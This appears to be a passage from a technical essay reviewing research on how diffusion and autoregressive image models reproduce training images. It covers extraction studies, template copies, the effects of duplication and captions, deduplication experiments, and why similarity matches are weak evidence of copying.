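*Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models* (Carlini et al., 2023) shows that Stable Diffusion, given the prompt "Ann Graham Lotz", can return a photograph of her from its training set almost unchanged. The copy differs from the original only slightly more than a heavily compressed JPEG would. Only that photograph, or a duplicate of it, could have supplied the same face, pose and background together, so in this case the closest training image shaped the output far more than the rest of the training set did.

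### The early searches for copies

Somepalli, Singla and colleagues (2022), in *Diffusion Art or Digital Forgery*, looked for copied objects and backgrounds as well as copies of whole pictures. They drew 9,000 captions at random from 12 million images used late in Stable Diffusion 1.4's training, and had the model generate one picture from each. They then used SSCD, a network trained to detect copied images, to find each picture's closest match among the 12 million. About 170 pictures, or 1.88%, scored above 0.5, a level at which the researchers saw a good deal of copying. None of the 9,000 pictures matched the image its caption came from. Instead, certain phrases in the prompts led the model to copy from other images. With "Canvas Wall Art Print" in the prompt, about a fifth of the pictures contained the same sofa.

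Nasr and colleagues looked for nearly identical copies of whole training images. As the prompts most likely to produce them, they used the captions of the 350,000 most duplicated training images, and they generated 500 pictures from each, or 175 million. Different seeds normally give different pictures, so they flagged a caption if at least ten of its 500 pictures were nearly identical. They compared the flagged pictures with the training images and found 94 copies within a pixel distance of 0.15, on a scale from 0 to 1. Checking the top 1,000 candidates by eye brought the total to 109.

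The researchers repeated the search on Imagen, a Google model with more than twice as many weights, and found copies of 23 of its 1,000 most duplicated images. That is 2.3%, against 0.03% for Stable Diffusion, but the Stable Diffusion search included many images with fewer duplicates. A fairer comparison uses the training images least like any others. Imagen copied three of 500, each of which appeared only once in its training set, while Stable Diffusion copied none of 10,000. The researchers suggest that Imagen copies more because it is larger and trained for longer on fewer images, but the comparison can't separate these causes.

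Later searches needed fewer prompts. Webster (2023), in *A Reproducible Extraction of Training Images from Diffusion Models*, used captions that gave an unusually clear picture after a single denoising step. Yarkoni, Sharif and Livni (2025), in *Reconstructing Template-Memorized Images from Natural Prompts*, had no access to the training set and combined product names from online shops, such as "area rug", with a few patterns and colours. The counts in the table come from their comparison of the four studies.

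| Study | Prompts | Pictures per prompt | What counted as a copy | Copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Somepalli and colleagues | 9,000 random captions | 1 | Any match above 0.5, including parts of pictures | 170 |
| Nasr and colleagues | 350,000 captions of heavily duplicated images | 500 | Whole images, nearly identical | 109 |
| Webster | 30,000 captions of duplicated images | 500 | Whole images, or all but one region | 153 |
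| Yarkoni and colleagues | 108 product names | About 100 | Layouts shared by many product pictures | 67 |

Dividing the last column by the number of pictures gives figures that differ by a factor of tens of thousands, mostly because the studies used different methods. The 1.88% is a share of generated pictures, whereas the 109 is a count of distinct training images. Each of those 109 images turned up in at least ten near-identical pictures, so at least 6 in a million pictures were copies, rather than the 0.6 in a million found by dividing 109 by 175 million. Neither study measured how often an ordinary user gets a copy.

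The Maryland group behind the 1.88% figure came closer to that in a second paper, *Understanding and Mitigating Copying in Diffusion Models* (Somepalli, Singla and colleagues, 2023). They used Stable Diffusion 2.1 to generate images from 100,000 prompts written by real users, then compared those images with about 400 million training images. About 1.2% had a similarity score above 0.5. Some of these were false matches between pictures with simple textures, but the search could also have missed copies because it left out about 60% of the training set.

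### Copies with one part changed

Many copies reproduce a whole training image except for one region. Online shops often put hundreds of designs on the same stock photograph, so the training set contains hundreds of pictures of one person in one pose, with a different T-shirt in each. A model can memorise the person and the pose and fill in a new design. Webster named these copies "template verbatims" and found that newer systems still produced them, even after their developers removed duplicates from the training data.

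Of the 108 product names that Yarkoni and colleagues tried on Stable Diffusion 1.4, 43 produced at least one such template. The prompt "blue Unisex T-Shirt", for example, was enough to produce one. Some templates contained real people's faces, although the prompts named nobody. Such phrases occur in only about one in 2,200 of the Stable Diffusion prompts in a large public collection. But when the researchers took 35 short prompts containing them from collections of real prompts, 15 produced a known template.

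For a template, calling the closest training image the source is slightly misleading, because every image in the family supplies the person and the pose, and none needs to supply the design. In *The Null Is the Hard Part*, Majhi and Bagchi (2026) show how much this matters for measurement. They tested whether Stable Diffusion 2 copied any of 164 training images when given the matching captions. When they compared each generated image only with the training image for its caption, they could confirm no copies, yet 1,184 of the 1,576 generated images copied some training image on the list.

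### Newer models

The evidence on newer models is patchy. *You Don't Need All That Attention* (2026) tested Stable Diffusion 3.0 on 500 prompts from earlier work on copying, and only 39 produced a similarity above 0.3, a looser threshold than 0.5. That is a large improvement, but the paper notes that other researchers had chosen the prompts for older models. A fair test would look for new prompts in the newer model's own training data.

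Yarkoni and colleagues reused product names that had produced copies in Stable Diffusion 1.4. Stable Diffusion 3.5, Flux-Schnell and Midjourney 6.1 still copied some templates, though less than the older models did. Sometimes only a detail remained, as when a prompt for a round beach towel no longer reproduced the shop's photograph but still produced a person in the same pose.

The trend can reverse under a different measure. *MMDT* (2025), a benchmark for models that handle text and images, reports that later versions of Stable Diffusion memorise more, and that version 2 memorises the most of the models tested. It found strong memorisation of concepts but much less of exact pixels. This need not mean that later versions copy more, because a model that gets better at depicting what a caption describes will probably also score higher on conceptual similarity. The benchmark also found that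 six open models tended to reproduce the Getty Images watermark. Getty puts it on photographs of every kind, so a model can reproduce the watermark without copying any one photograph.

The highest recent counts come from autoregressive models, which build an image piece by piece. In *Privacy Attacks on Image AutoRegressive Models*, Kowalczuk, Dubiński and colleagues (2025) picked 5,000 promising training images for each model, supplied the first part of each image and let the model complete it. They recovered 698 training images from VAR-d30, 36 from RAR-XXL and 5 from MAR-H, but none from smaller versions of these models. A typed prompt gives a model far less help, so 698 out of 5,000 is not comparable with any rate for diffusion models. However, the method did not reproduce images from outside the training set, so the supplied part alone cannot explain the copies.

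These results suggest that the old prompts now produce whole-image copies much less often, but that models still copy parts and layouts. They don't show how often any recent model copies training images, in whole or in part, in ordinary use.

### Why some images get copied

Duplication is the best-supported explanation for near-copies. In the 2022 study by Somepalli and colleagues, training images that closely matched a generated image had an average of 34.1 copies in the training set, compared with 11.6 for a random training image. Most of the images that Nasr and colleagues extracted had at least 100 near-duplicates, though the team had deliberately searched among duplicated images.

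*From Modes to Memories* (2026) tested duplication by training a model on CIFAR-10 with 64 of the photographs repeated, eight of them twice, eight of them 8 times, and so on up to 800 times. Of 50,000 generated pictures, 16,605 were copies of a repeated photograph. That is a third of the output, although the repeated photographs made up only about a fifth of the enlarged training set. The rest of the output can still be new. *Generalization of Diffusion Models Arises with a Balanced Representation Space* (2025) found that a model trained on a partly duplicated set produced two distinct groups of pictures, one very close to training images and one not. The same model can therefore depend on a single photograph for some pictures but not for others.

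Captions also affect copying. In their 2023 paper, Somepalli and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion 2.1 further on small collections of images with different kinds of captions. Copying was lowest when every image had the caption "An image" and highest when each had its own description. Unique captions made of random words led to less copying than descriptions did. The researchers compare a specific caption to a key that retrieves a particular image. Copying increased with the number of times they repeated an image with the same caption, but fell when they gave the repeats different captions. Similarly, Stable Diffusion 1.4 copied heavily duplicated images only if their captions were also alike.

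Longer training increases copying, as it does in small models. Favero and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion 2.1 further on subsets of 10,000 captioned images, and copying began after a training time proportional to the number of images. Between steps 8,192 and 262,144, the similarity between generated images and their closest training images doubled.

It is less clear whether rarity makes copying more likely. Imagen copied three unusual images that had no duplicates, but Nasr and colleagues did not test ordinary images without duplicates for comparison. Kowalczuk and colleagues noticed that many of the images they recovered had unusual backgrounds, and they suggest that part of such a background is enough to identify the one training image it came from. *Diffusion Models Preferentially Memorize Prototypical Examples* (2026) argues the opposite, based on experiments with artificial data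 in which models that had not yet memorised everything were biased towards the most common features. Both views may be right if models copy common parts from many images but need a distinctive prompt or fragment to retrieve a whole image.

Some images are easier to copy than others. Nasr and colleagues extracted 1,280 CIFAR-10 images from diffusion models and 361 from a generative adversarial network, and 244 images were on both lists, compared with about ten expected by chance.

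### How duplicates both raise and lower influence

Nasr and colleagues also tried to tell from a model's loss whether it had trained on a particular CIFAR-10 image. The hardest images to classify this way were all duplicates. So the images a model is most likely to copy are also the hardest to detect individually in its training set.

In the ideal denoiser, a photograph's share of the estimate grows with the number of copies in the training set. Suppose that at some step each copy has a weight of 1, and all the other training images together have a weight of 10. With m copies, the photograph's share is m/(m + 10).

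| Copies in the training set | Photograph's share | Loss if one copy goes | Loss if all copies go |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.1% | 9.1 points | 9.1 points |
| 10 | 50.0% | 2.6 points | 50.0 points |
| 100 | 90.9% | 0.1 points | 90.9 points |

Increasing the number of copies from one to 100 makes the group ten times as influential, but any one copy only about a hundredth as influential. As with the two photographs of one lighthouse, an experimenter has to remove every copy to see their full effect.

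### Retraining without the duplicates

OpenAI ran such a test while preparing DALL·E 2. An earlier model had reproduced training images for a few hundred of 50,000 training captions. Almost all of these images were simple graphics, and all had near-duplicates in the training set, such as the same clock face showing different times. The company grouped similar images and kept one from each group, which removed almost a quarter of the training set. It then trained two models with identical settings, one on the full set and one on the reduced set. The second model reproduced no training image for any of the 50,000 captions, even when the company searched the whole training set for matches. Human judges slightly preferred the second model's images.

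One image from each group was still in the training set, but a single example was not enough to produce a copy, so the earlier copying had depended on repetition. OpenAI did not report removing the same number of random images for comparison, but a smaller training set would normally increase copying, so the smaller size is unlikely to explain the result. The test could easily have missed occasional copies, though, because it appears to have used one picture per caption.

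*Scaling Rectified Flow Transformers for High-Resolution Image Synthesis* (2024), the paper that introduced Stable Diffusion 3, describes a more demanding search for copies. The researchers trained one model on data without exact duplicates and another on data without near-duplicates either, then generated 500 pictures from each of 350,000 captions, as Nasr and colleagues had. They counted the captions that repeatedly gave nearly the same picture, which is a sign of copying but not proof of it. Removing near-duplicates cut the number of these captions to a fifth.

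On CIFAR-10 the effect was smaller. Nasr and colleagues removed 5,275 of the 50,000 images as duplicates and retrained, and the number of copied images fell from 1,280 to 986. Models trained on many passes over a small collection can evidently memorise images that occur only once. In large collections, copying also persists after duplicates are removed because of templates. Yarkoni and colleagues found that searches for duplicates had missed many variants of the same product picture.

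### What a match can and can't establish

Two pictures can be close in pixel distance simply because they contain little detail. When Nasr and colleagues counted every generated picture within a distance of 0.05 of a CIFAR-10 training image as a copy, nearly all the matches were blue skies or green landscapes. They therefore counted a generated picture as a copy only if it was much closer to one training image than to that image's 50 nearest neighbours.

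Prompts create another kind of false match. A picture generated from the caption "red lighthouse in fog" will look more like the photograph with that caption than like a random photograph, whether or not the model memorised the captioned photograph. Majhi and Bagchi measured this with 2,365 training images that Stable Diffusion 1.4 was not known to have memorised. A test that compared each image with random ones wrongly flagged 596 of them, while the fixed threshold of 0.5 flagged only one. But in that check each picture had only one training image to match, whereas a search through 400 million images has many more chances of finding a coincidental match.

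Training models with and without a given image can help distinguish copying from coincidence. Nasr and colleagues covered the left half of 100 CIFAR-10 images and asked models that had trained on the complete image, and others that had not, to fill it in. The best attempts were much closer to the original when the model had trained on it. A model that has never seen an image can still guess a plausible left half, so only the difference between the two groups of models is evidence of memorisation.

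Finding no match is even weaker evidence. The 2022 search covered 12 million images, less than 0.6% of Stable Diffusion's training data, and they did not include Munch's *The Scream*, which the model could reproduce. A copy may also appear for only a few random seeds. Majhi and Bagchi examined 61 images that earlier researchers had verified as memorised. Their main test, which measures typical rather than occasional copying, confirmed only 36. A version based on each image's closest copy confirmed about 46.

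Even if a perfect search found no near-copy of a picture in the training set, that would not show that the whole set had shaped the picture. Nasr and colleagues suggest that if their attacks had failed, it might have refuted the idea that models only copy and blend training images. But if a picture's patches came from different photographs, as the patch rules allow, the picture could depend almost entirely on a few photographs without being a near-copy of any.
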